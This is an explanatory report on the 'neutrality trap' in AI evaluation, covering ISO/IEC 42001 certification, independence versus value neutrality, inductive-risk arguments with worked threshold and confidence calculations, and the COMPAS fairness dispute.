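# The neutrality trap: can evaluators certify AI alignment without taking sides?

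## What do AI evaluators certify, and what would it mean to be neutral?

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it might cause. Developers evaluate their own systems, and government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial certification firms also evaluate them. Here, "evaluator" means any public or private body outside the developer that tests, audits or certifies an AI system.

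Governments, customers and the public want evaluators to tell them whether a system is safe, fair or aligned (roughly, whether it does what people intend and value). These properties are harder to certify than a battery's voltage because each involves a judgment about what is good or acceptable, and people disagree about that. Evaluators who make this judgment can look partisan to people who disagree with it. If they leave it to somebody else, their certificate may cover much less than readers suppose. The best-known AI certificate in use today avoids the problem by covering how a company manages its AI work rather than the AI itself.

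### The chain behind a certificate

Certification is far older than AI, and the AI field has borrowed its procedures more or less unchanged. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many of the world's technical standards, also publish the vocabulary of certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". The definition doesn't limit what the need may be or who may state it, so it covers certifiers of both pressure valves and kosher food.

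The process starts when somebody writes down the requirements. An evaluator then collects evidence, and may test or audit to do so. Testing means following a set procedure to determine some characteristic of the thing being evaluated. Auditing means gathering information and working out how far that thing meets requirements fixed beforehand. Next the evaluator reviews whether the evidence is adequate, decides, and issues a statement. If the developer issues the statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. If it comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product, they call it certification. Accreditation is a similar statement by another body that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

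The AI developer Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 that illustrates every link in the chain. The standard was ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning a company's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI risk. Anthropic (2025) named the certifier as Schellman Compliance and the accreditor as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body. The requirements for certifiers in this programme now include a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. At the top of the chain is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over from two older organisations and has been the international authority on accreditation since 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* page.

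Certifiers compete for this business. BSI (2026), the British standards firm, advertises accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies. The think tank CEPA lists Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM as certificate holders, and calls ISO/IEC 42001 the first global trust mark for AI.

The auditors in these cases checked the organisation. The standard has thirty-eight controls under nine objectives, by the count in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), and it requires a company to assess risks and, where the stakes for people are high, impacts. Certificates typically last three years, with annual audits in between. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding technical assurance to the standard, states that conformity does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system such as a robotaxi. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction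 and adds that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical medical company that holds the certificate and still needs a "notified body", the outside assessor that EU law requires for certain products, to examine its diagnostic tool.

The marketing is less clear about what is being certified. DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) announced that the firm could now certify organisations for "Responsible & Trustworthy AI". This is accurate because the certification applies to organisations, but a hurried buyer could easily think that someone had tested the AI.

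### Measuring, auditing, certifying and advising

People use "evaluation" to mean measurement, auditing, certification or advice, which call for different amounts of judgment. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about drug doses. One firm measures the chatbot's accuracy by asking it 200 questions and reports that three answers were wrong. A second firm audits the chatbot by comparing this 1.5% error rate with the hospital's written limit of 2%, and finds that the chatbot meets it. If the second firm then publishes a formal statement that the chatbot conforms to the hospital's standard, it has certified the chatbot. A consultant advises the hospital to let only nurses use the chatbot.

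The 2% limit is an acceptance threshold, the level of measured risk or performance at which a system passes. Somebody at the hospital chose it by weighing wrong doses against the staff time saved, and no amount of testing could have settled that choice. The measuring firm didn't need to know the limit, but the certifier needs it to say whether the system passes.

Evaluators of the most capable AI models have so far mostly measured them and given some advice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as any paying user, and developers went on changing the systems after the reports were written. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, however, tested some models before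 release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The research group METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real, if basic, audits. They recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a public-interest "auditor of auditors" above it, both of which were still missing.

AI assurance is a sizeable business outside frontier AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in a British AI assurance market worth about £1 billion in 2024, though independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of it.

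### What "aligned" adds to a test result

An AI system is aligned to the extent that its goals and behaviour match what some person or group intends or values. This definition is incomplete until someone specifies the person or group. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the real question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

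Alignment also differs from safety, although the two words often appear together. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats alignment as one kind of system requirement, because intentions and needs are subjective human values. It warns that a system can meet a well-meant requirement and still be dangerous. For example, a delivery robot might do exactly what its owner wants and still hit a cyclist in fog.

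Now take two statements about the same chatbot:

- On 1 March, this version of the model refused 98 of the 100 requests on a published list.
- This model is aligned.

Anyone with access to the model and the list can check the first statement, and people with different values should get the same count, apart from some randomness in the model's answers and some borderline replies. Establishing the second takes several further steps. The list has to cover the requests that matter. Refusal has to be the right response to each of them, which is doubtful if one is a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Ninety-eight refusals have to be enough, which surely depends on whether the two failures were rude jokes or recipes for nerve gas. Someone also has to weigh the harm of refusing too much, since a model that refused everything would have scored 100.

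There is also a factual gap, because a model may behave differently on requests that nobody listed. More testing narrows this gap, but deciding how much is enough still involves a value judgment, because it depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk.

A developer can shorten the distance by publishing a specification, a written statement of how the system should behave, that others can test the system against. "The model follows its specification in 98% of cases" is then much like the first statement, but a reader can't learn from it whether the specification is a good one.

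### Independence, impartiality and value neutrality

When evaluators call themselves neutral, they usually mean one of three things, and the standards help to separate two of them. One is independence, which ISO/IEC define as the freedom of a person or organisation "from the control or authority of another". In AI the worry is as much about money as about control, so independence also has to include not depending financially on the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and the field to look for alternatives to having the audited company pay. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also includes freedom from undue influence by whoever supplies the computers and model access for the tests.

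ISO/IEC defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An impartial certifier applies the standard the same way to friends and strangers.

Value neutrality means making no judgment about what is good, acceptable or fair. The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not include it among its four "basic concepts", which are specified requirement, procedure, impartiality and independence. Older standards for certifiers do use the word "neutrality", but in connection with impartiality, which can cause confusion. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016), a set of training slides from an accreditor, reproduces a note that lists "neutrality" with "fairness" and "detachment" among words that convey impartiality. ERA's *Impartiality* entry, in a glossary kept by the EU's railway agency, gives nearly the same list from the standard for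 product certifiers. A certifier who claims neutrality in this sense is claiming to have no improper stake in the result. The kosher certifier can honestly claim this when it treats two rival bakeries exactly alike, even though the standard it applies is entirely religious.

An evaluator can have any one of the three without the others:

- **Independence alone.** A campaign group takes no money from AI companies and answers to none of them. It goes easy on a company whose founder it admires, and it judges every system by its own view of what is harmful.
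- **Impartiality alone.** A contractor works under a developer's direction and lives on its fees, but scores that developer's models and its rivals' by the same rules and would report a failure as readily as a pass. The rules embody a view of which outputs are harmful.
- **Value neutrality alone.** A testing firm that depends on one client reports bare counts and never comments on whether they are good or bad. It also reruns the test until the client's count looks better.

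Most certification safeguards protect the first two. Accreditors look for conflicts of interest, and the AI proposals add disclosure rules and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. These safeguards cannot make an evaluator neutral about values, which was never their purpose.

Neutrality may also come in degrees. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be approximated even when it can't be fully reached. The paper is about the political slant of AI models, but the idea also applies fairly well to evaluators. A table of refusal counts is more neutral than a pass mark, even though somebody still had to choose what to count.

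### The neutrality trap

This report calls the dilemma described below the "neutrality trap", a phrase borrowed from conflict resolution. In *The Neutrality Trap*, Mayer and Font-Guzmán (2022) argue that mediators and other conflict professionals can help preserve an unjust arrangement by following their instinct to bring both sides together. Their objection, that neutrality serves the status quo, differs from the one raised here. The phrase does not seem to have an established use in writing on AI evaluation.

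1. Safety, fairness and alignment are value-laden properties: nobody can define them, or set a pass mark for them, without a value judgment. *(Conceptual.)*
2. Certifying that a system has such a property therefore requires a value judgment from someone. *(Conceptual; it follows from 1.)*
3. An evaluator who makes that judgment loses trust among people who disagree with it. *(Empirical.)*
4. An evaluator who declines either relies on a judgment made elsewhere or issues a certificate that is no longer about the property. *(Conceptual; it follows from 2.)*
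5. Readers often fail to notice which of these has happened. *(Empirical.)*
6. So an evaluator either pays in credibility with some people, or hides the judgment, or empties the certificate.

Evaluators can answer the first premise by defining "aligned" as "conforms to this specification", which makes certification a factual matter. This is a sensible way to work for many purposes, but the evaluator is then declining to judge and leaving the judgment to whoever wrote the specification. Premise 4 already covers this case.

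Evaluators often shift judgments like this elsewhere. Adan and colleagues distinguish between the authority to set a test's rules, including what counts as harm and which metrics to use, the authority to contribute tasks under someone else's rules, and control of the computers that run the test. In a 2025 joint exercise of the AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. An institute that only runs tests designed by others may be entirely independent of the developer and still inherit all the values built into those tests.

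Relocating the judgment is sometimes desirable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a family of proposals, associated with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield among others, in which the state sets the safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify developers against them. A legislature has a better claim than a testing firm to decide how much risk the public should bear. Relocation looks much worse if the developer under test quietly supplies the standard. So premise 4 describes a real drawback only when the judgment passes to someone who has no right to make it, or when nobody can tell who is making it.

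Evaluators can't always avoid choosing a standard. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US government agency, proposes questions that an AI audit should answer. One is whether a system's controls and performance are "as claimed", which an auditor can check. Another is whether the system has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree". To answer that, an auditor has to use an existing standard of sufficiency or set one.

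Most of the uncertainty is in the two empirical premises. How well Premise 3 holds surely depends on the subject. An evaluator who fails a model for explaining how to make nerve gas will offend almost nobody, while one who fails it for its answers on abortion or immigration can expect strong objections. There is some reason to think evaluators gain from seeming neutral. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* attributes part of the political support for AI evaluations to their "air of scientific neutrality", but this is one commentator's interpretation and doesn't measure what happens to trust when evaluators no longer seem neutral.

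The closest precedent for premise 5 is financial auditing, in which Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors take on a more modest job. Decades of practice and reform have not closed the gap.

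## Why is calling an AI safe or aligned a value judgment?

The neutrality trap starts from the premise that nobody can call an AI system safe or aligned without making a value judgment. Philosophers have developed two arguments for this premise. The first is that words like "safe" evaluate a thing as well as describe it. The second, based on inductive risk, is that how much testing is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. People can partly answer the first argument by agreeing on a definition, but the second would still apply.

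### Words that describe and evaluate

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" for ideas that both describe and evaluate. For example, someone who calls a police raid "brutal" roughly describes what happened and condemns it, whereas someone who calls it "wrong" condemns it without describing what the police did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives an example closer to AI, "dangerous technology", which combines an uncertain prediction about harm with a judgment about the risks.

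"Safe" is thick in the same way, and the people who write safety standards are open about it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is for committees that put safety requirements into standards, and it defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and engineers can try to estimate both. But tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The first edition used the phrase "unacceptable risk of harm", which also requires a value judgment.

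ISO/IEC list several factors that can help set the tolerable level of risk, including society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the product's suitability for its purpose, and cost-effectiveness. They also want the level reviewed when new technology makes lower risks affordable, so an unchanged product could stop being safe because someone invented a cheap guard for it.

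Under this definition, evaluators can largely avoid making value judgments of their own where people agree, because what a society accepts is a fact they can find out. Williams thought that an outsider could learn to apply a community's thick concepts without sharing its values, and an atheist could presumably inspect a kosher kitchen. Similarly, an evaluator can report that hardly anyone thinks a hospital chatbot may invent drug doses. But suppose a survey finds that 55% of people would accept some risk from a chatbot and 45% wouldn't. The result doesn't determine whether a bare majority is enough, or whether the people most exposed to the risk should count for more. Whoever decides that is making a value judgment, and the decision gets harder if the chatbot is sold in fifty countries.

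Calling a model "aligned" is a value judgment mainly when the word stands alone, as it might in the title of a certificate. "This model is aligned" sounds like praise, and few people would say it of a model that faithfully helps a fraudster write convincing letters. But a person can say that the model is aligned with the fraudster while disapproving of both. Naming the person or specification that a model is aligned with removes much of the praise.

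The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who works on the science of well-being, uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical hypothesis in which at least one variable is defined in a way that presupposes a value judgment. One example is "Long commutes reduce well-being." Researchers can measure commutes and questionnaire answers, but they need some view of what makes a life go well before they can treat the answers as a measure of well-being. "Extra refusal training makes chatbots safer" is also a mixed claim. It may well be true if "safer" means giving fewer dangerous answers, but the same transcripts may show that it is false if "safer" also covers helping a user whose child has swallowed bleach. Researchers can test the claim, but only after someone has decided which harms count.

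Evaluators could respond by dropping the thick words. ISO/IEC recommend roughly this, warning that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". The AI equivalent would be "refused 98 of the 100 listed requests". This is good advice, but it has a drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher John Dupré argues that neutral translations of thick terms lose something because we use those terms for things that matter to us. A hotel owner who buys a slip-resistant floor still has to decide whether it is safe for guests in their eighties.

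A government could also decree what "safe" means. For licensing purposes, it might classify a chatbot as unsafe if it gives a dangerous answer to more than 1% of some well-defined class of medical questions. As with a developer's specification, whoever wrote the definition would be making the value judgment. An evaluator would still have to infer from a limited number of tests whether a given chatbot exceeded the limit.

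### How sure is sure enough?

In his 1953 paper "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" ("qua" means "as"), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people want to be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison.

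Jeffrey (1956) illustrated the point in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* before arguing against Rudner's conclusion. If inspectors tested samples from a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate ball bearings, and the results made both batches equally likely to be good, they might reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave inductive risk its name. As Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains, Hempel distinguished four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. For an AI evaluator the two errors are certifying an unsafe system and refusing a safe one. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system is unsafe. Let C_certify be the cost of wrongly certifying and C_refuse the cost of wrongly refusing, each measured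 by how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Then:

- The expected cost of certifying is *p* × C_certify.
- The expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*) × C_refuse.

An evaluator who wants the lower expected cost should certify only if *p* × C_certify is less than (1 − *p*) × C_refuse. Rearranging gives the rule:

*p* < C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_certify)

The highest acceptable probability that a chatbot is unsafe depends only on how many times worse it is to wrongly certify it than to wrongly refuse it. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% probability that a chatbot is unsafe. If wrongly certifying it is 9 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the limit is 1/10, or 10%, and the chatbot passes. If wrongly certifying it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1/100, or 1%, and it fails. A ratio of 9 might suit a chatbot that suggests recipes, and a ratio of 99 might suit one that suggests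 drug doses. Two evaluators could agree about every test result and the 5% probability but reach opposite decisions because they used different ratios.

Most evaluators never write down how much worse it is to certify an unsafe AI than to refuse a safe one. But if they are trying to minimize expected harm, their decisions imply a ratio. An evaluator who would certify an AI with a 3% probability of being unsafe but refuse one at 5% is acting as if wrongful certification were between 19 and 32 times as harmful as wrongful refusal.

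No test can supply the ratio or the hospital's 2% limit on wrong answers. DNV, a firm that certifies ships and industrial equipment, says in *Risk criteria* that technical advice can guide such choices but not determine them. Wrongful refusal hurts the developer and the patients who would have had a useful tool, while wrongful certification hurts the patients who get a bad answer. So choosing a ratio of 9 rather than 99 means taking a position on how much one group's losses count against another's.

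Even the aim of minimising expected loss is open to dispute. A very cautious evaluator might look only at the worst outcome of each choice. If certifying an unsafe system is worse than rejecting a safe one, this evaluator would refuse to certify any system with any chance of being unsafe, however good its test results. Jeffrey discusses a more refined version of this approach, the statistician Abraham Wald's "minimax" criterion. He considers it too pessimistic as a general policy, though sensible in some circumstances that nobody has managed to specify. People would disagree about whether catastrophic risks from AI are among those circumstances.

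### One set of results, two verdicts

Statisticians meet the same problem when they choose a confidence level. Suppose the standard requires a failure rate below 1%, and the evaluator runs 300 independent tests without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *f*)^300. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

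- At 95% confidence, *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%.
- At 99% confidence, *f* = 1 − 0.01^(1/300), or about 1.52%.

The system has been shown to meet the 1% limit if the evaluator requires 95% confidence, but not if the evaluator requires 99%. The evaluator cannot determine which level to use from the 300 transcripts.

Requiring more confidence isn't necessarily more responsible, because it catches more bad systems but also rejects more good ones. An evaluator who insists on 99% confidence needs 459 tests without a failure. A good system that fails only once in a thousand tries has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests, and about a 37% chance in 459. Douglas describes the same trade-off in toxicology, where researchers compare cancer rates in rats that have and haven't received a chemical. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms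 but more missed dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more rats, can reduce both. An AI evaluator could likewise run thousands of tests and allow a few failures, but somebody has to pay for the tests and decide when to stop.

A confidence level is also different from the *p* in the earlier rule, which is the probability that the system is unsafe. To calculate *p*, the evaluator needs an opinion about the failure rate before testing begins. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely then, the probability that the rate exceeds 1% after 300 clean tests is 0.99^301, or about 4.9%. This is almost the same as the 5% that passed with one cost ratio and failed with the other. An evaluator who began with more trust in the developer would get a lower figure.

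Both calculations assume that everyone agrees on what happened in the tests. Douglas's main addition to Rudner's argument is that inductive risk begins earlier, when researchers choose methods and classify their data. In studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, experts disagreed about whether some rat tissue samples showed cancer. An AI evaluator has the same difficulty with a reply that is arguably dangerous. Counting one such reply as a failure raises the 95% limit from 0.99% to about 1.57%, so the system no longer passes.

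### What the defenders of value-free science get right

Many scientists and philosophers have held that moral and political values should influence the gathering and assessment of evidence as little as possible. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. It allows "epistemic" values such as accuracy and simplicity, which are supposed to help scientists find the truth. In *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality*, Van Bouwel reports a broad consensus among philosophers of science that full neutrality is unachievable. That doesn't refute the ideal if neutrality can be approximated, as Raz held.

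Evaluators have good reasons to aim for neutrality. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) appeals to democracy, arguing that if experts' moral views shape the findings governments rely on, a handful of experts are partly choosing society's goals. The same worry applies to an AI testing firm whose idea of acceptable risk decides which products millions of people can use.

The sociologist Max Weber is the most famous defender of value neutrality, and critics have often caricatured his view. According to Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, Weber expected values to determine which questions were worth asking, as when people study poverty because they care about it, but denied that research could authoritatively establish a value conclusion. On this view, an evaluator may count a chatbot's dangerous answers because people care about danger, but oversteps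 by presenting "this many is acceptable" as a test finding. This seems right, and Rudner's argument doesn't contradict it, but his argument does make Weber's advice hard to follow for anyone whose job is to say "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

Isaac Levi replied to Rudner in 1960 that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. Audi (1982) develops this idea in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, using Rudner's drug example. A scientist might accept that a drug is non-toxic, plan further tests, and still refuse to support its general use. The scientist could accept the hypothesis on purely scientific standards, but refusing to support the drug's use would be a moral decision. Levi added that scientists commit themselves to shared rules of inference when they join the profession. If a field's rules set the required level of evidence, individual scientists don't need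 to make a further value judgment when they apply it.

Levi's distinction makes sense for a physicist deciding what to believe about electrons, but it helps a certifier much less, because people issue certificates so that others will act on them. The philosopher John Norton, a severe critic of Rudner, argues in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that Rudner "simply got it wrong" about scientists as scientists. He thinks the ethical judgments arise when scientists act as members of society, for instance when they decide whether to endorse a procedure in a published manual for preparing drugs. Issuing a safety certificate is very similar, so even on his view certifiers make ethical judgments.

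The appeal to shared rules is more promising, since a profession could agree that everyone will use 95% confidence. But somebody has to choose that threshold, and the community's values may well influence the choice. According to Audi, Levi didn't at first take a position on whether the rules of inference would give every investigator the same threshold.

### Reporting the probability and stopping there

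Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. He thought they should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

His reason was that no single decision can suit everyone who relies on it. A vet giving the polio vaccine to a pet monkey can reasonably accept a higher probability of contamination than a doctor giving it to a child. If the scientist declares the vaccine clean, the standard may be too lax for the doctor, and if the scientist rejects it, the standard may be too strict for the vet. Using the strictest standard for everybody would give the wrong answer to people with less at stake. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the vaccine is clean, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

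A firm that only measures AI systems can largely follow this advice. It can publish "no failures in 300 tests", along with the transcripts and the upper limits on the failure rate at several confidence levels. The recipe company and the hospital can then each apply their own cost ratio.

A certifier can't do the same, because a certificate is either issued or withheld. The certifier can add caveats and print the 5% on the front page, but at some probability it would have refused to sign. Replacing pass and fail with grades from A to E doesn't help, since it creates four thresholds instead of one. Jeffrey does leave certifiers one option, which is to decide separately for each use. A certificate "for suggesting recipes" could use a ratio of 9 and one "for suggesting drug doses" a ratio of 99. This is more sensible than a general certificate of safety, but it involves more value judgments.

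Rudner had already answered the proposal that scientists should stick to probabilities. He wrote that to determine that the probability is *p* is "nothing more than the acceptance by the scientist of the hypothesis" that it is *p*. An evaluator who reports 5% has decided that the evidence for 5% is good enough to publish. If the evidence actually supports 20%, the hospital will make a bad decision, so someone has to judge how much checking that possibility deserves.

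Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he conceded that such difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his account of science looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability.

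Betz's defence is better because it doesn't require exact probabilities. Scientists can weaken their claims until those claims are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range, showing what several models predict, saying only that something is possible, or stating a result that holds if certain assumptions do. Douglas objected in 2009 that every statement of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and that treating this further uncertainty as unimportant is always a moral judgment. Betz thinks that doubts about sufficiently cautious claims are like doubts about whether the external world exists.

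Who is right seems to depend on the claim. Betz is surely right about "no failures in 300 tests", if the transcripts are public and the replies are clear. But an evaluator might honestly estimate the probability that a model would help a terrorist make a weapon at between 1% and 5%, and that estimate would rest on disputed assumptions about terrorists as well as about the model. Widening the range until nobody could reasonably object might produce "between 0 and 60%", which would be useless. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* similarly argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result, and that climate science doesn't meet these conditions. Many forecasts about advanced AI probably don't either.

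Frisch (2020) argues in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* that hedging can violate a principle against "passing the buck", because scientists sometimes ought to offer their judgment. An evaluator who has spent two months with a model usually knows more about it than the school that wants to buy it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers have to make value judgments. Certifiers are in a similar position, with even less room to qualify what they say.

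### Applying someone else's standard

A certifier might object that these judgments are not its responsibility. A legislature or standards committee chose the costs, the limit and the confidence level, and the certifier only checks whether the system conforms. There are good reasons to divide the work this way. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* points out that Rudner's argument would require scientists to frame social decisions and assess all their consequences, and argues that individual scientists should not have that task. A testing laboratory has no special knowledge of what a hospital loses by going without a chatbot. It could also count the same risk twice by quietly adding a safety margin to one the regulator has already built in.

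The objection succeeds if the standard is precise enough. Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, allows that an expert who applies a rigid procedure to evidence specified beforehand may have no judgment left to make, provided that the procedure has no grey areas. She adds that somebody used judgment in choosing the procedure and the evidence, so the problem has only moved. How far it has moved depends on the wording:

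| What the standard requires | What the certifier still has to decide |
|---|---|
| No failures on these 300 prompts, marked by this written rule | How to mark any reply that the rule doesn't settle |
| A failure rate below 1% in normal use | Which prompts represent normal use, what counts as a failure, how many tests to run and how much confidence to demand |
| Risks reduced to a sufficient degree | All of the above, and what degree is sufficient |

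A certifier using the first standard can fairly claim to make almost no value judgments when it marks the tests. Under the second standard, it can pass or fail an AI that made no errors in 300 tests, depending on the confidence level it chooses, even though the standard contains an exact number.

Committees don't always try to remove this discretion. ISO/IEC tell drafters to decide whether the committee will assess the risks of known hazards or leave that to the standard's users, such as manufacturers. If manufacturers assess the risks, a certifier may end up checking a company's product against a limit the company chose.

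But precise standards can miss things. Suppose the 300 prompts are all in English, and the certifier knows that the developer will sell the chatbot mainly to clinics where patients speak Swahili. The chatbot passes, so it is true that it "conforms to the standard." In the same paper, Douglas compares an expert who makes a public claim to a person who shouts "Fire!" in a building, because both should expect other people to act on what they say and both are responsible for considering what happens if they are wrong. The certifier can sign, sign with a warning about Swahili, or refuse. The standard doesn't cover this choice, and the right one depends on how likely the clinics are to be misled and how badly patients could be hurt.

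## Where do values enter an actual AI evaluation?

Evaluators make most of their value judgments before they decide whether a system passes. They choose what to test, how to define it, which cases to try and who grades the answers, and a different choice on any of these could change the result. These judgments are easy to miss because they are mixed in with technical work.

Suppose a county wants an outside audit of a tool that predicts which defendants will commit another crime if a judge releases them before trial. The auditor's work has roughly seven steps:

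| Step | Technical part | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the property | Finding out what the records and access allow anyone to measure | Whether to examine fairness, accuracy or something else |
| Defining it | Working out what each definition implies | Which kind of equality the county owes defendants |
| Writing test cases | Sampling so that results hold beyond the sample | Which groups to compare, and whether rare but grave cases count extra |
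| Choosing graders | Measuring how often graders agree | Whose reading of a disputed case stands |
| Combining scores | Arithmetic and margins of error | How much a failure in one group or topic weighs against success in another |
| Setting the acceptance threshold | Estimating how likely the tool is to exceed the limit | How big a gap is tolerable |
| Wording the result | Stating the version, date and conditions | Whether to use a word like "fair", and how far to guard against misreading |

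Evaluators often settle the first step by contract. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before release, under an unpaid agreement to assess AI research and development. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research, and stated that its summary did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it in between. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can at least judge how much it matters.

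Combining scores can change the headline result, even though it looks like the most mechanical step. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. In the 90% figure, a poor choice of source counts as much as a false statement. Someone who cares mainly about whether voters get the facts right would lead with the 36%.

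### Two kinds of fairness that pull apart

The definition matters most when two reasonable definitions can't both hold. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a short identity in 2017 that shows when this happens for tools that sort people into "high risk" and "low risk". For the county's tool, it has four quantities, each measured separately within a group of defendants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
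- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, the tool correctly flags *p* × *N* × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who don't reoffend gives:

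FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does. With 2,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Missed | 300 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
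| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since four out of five flagged people in each reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged, and perhaps jailed until trial, as those in group B.

A more careful audit can't fix this. If the county requires a positive predictive value of 80% and a false positive rate of 4.4% in both groups, the tool has to miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in group A and 30% of those in group B. If the county requires equal error rates, for example a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 17.5% in both groups, then a flag in group B is right only half the time. The tool can have both equal predictive value and equal error rates only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or it never flags anyone wrongly. So an auditor who has to certify this tool as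 "fair" must choose which equality to certify, or rely on somebody else's choice.

A real dispute of this kind began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that it predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims were broadly accurate, and no further testing could have settled whose standard of fairness was right.

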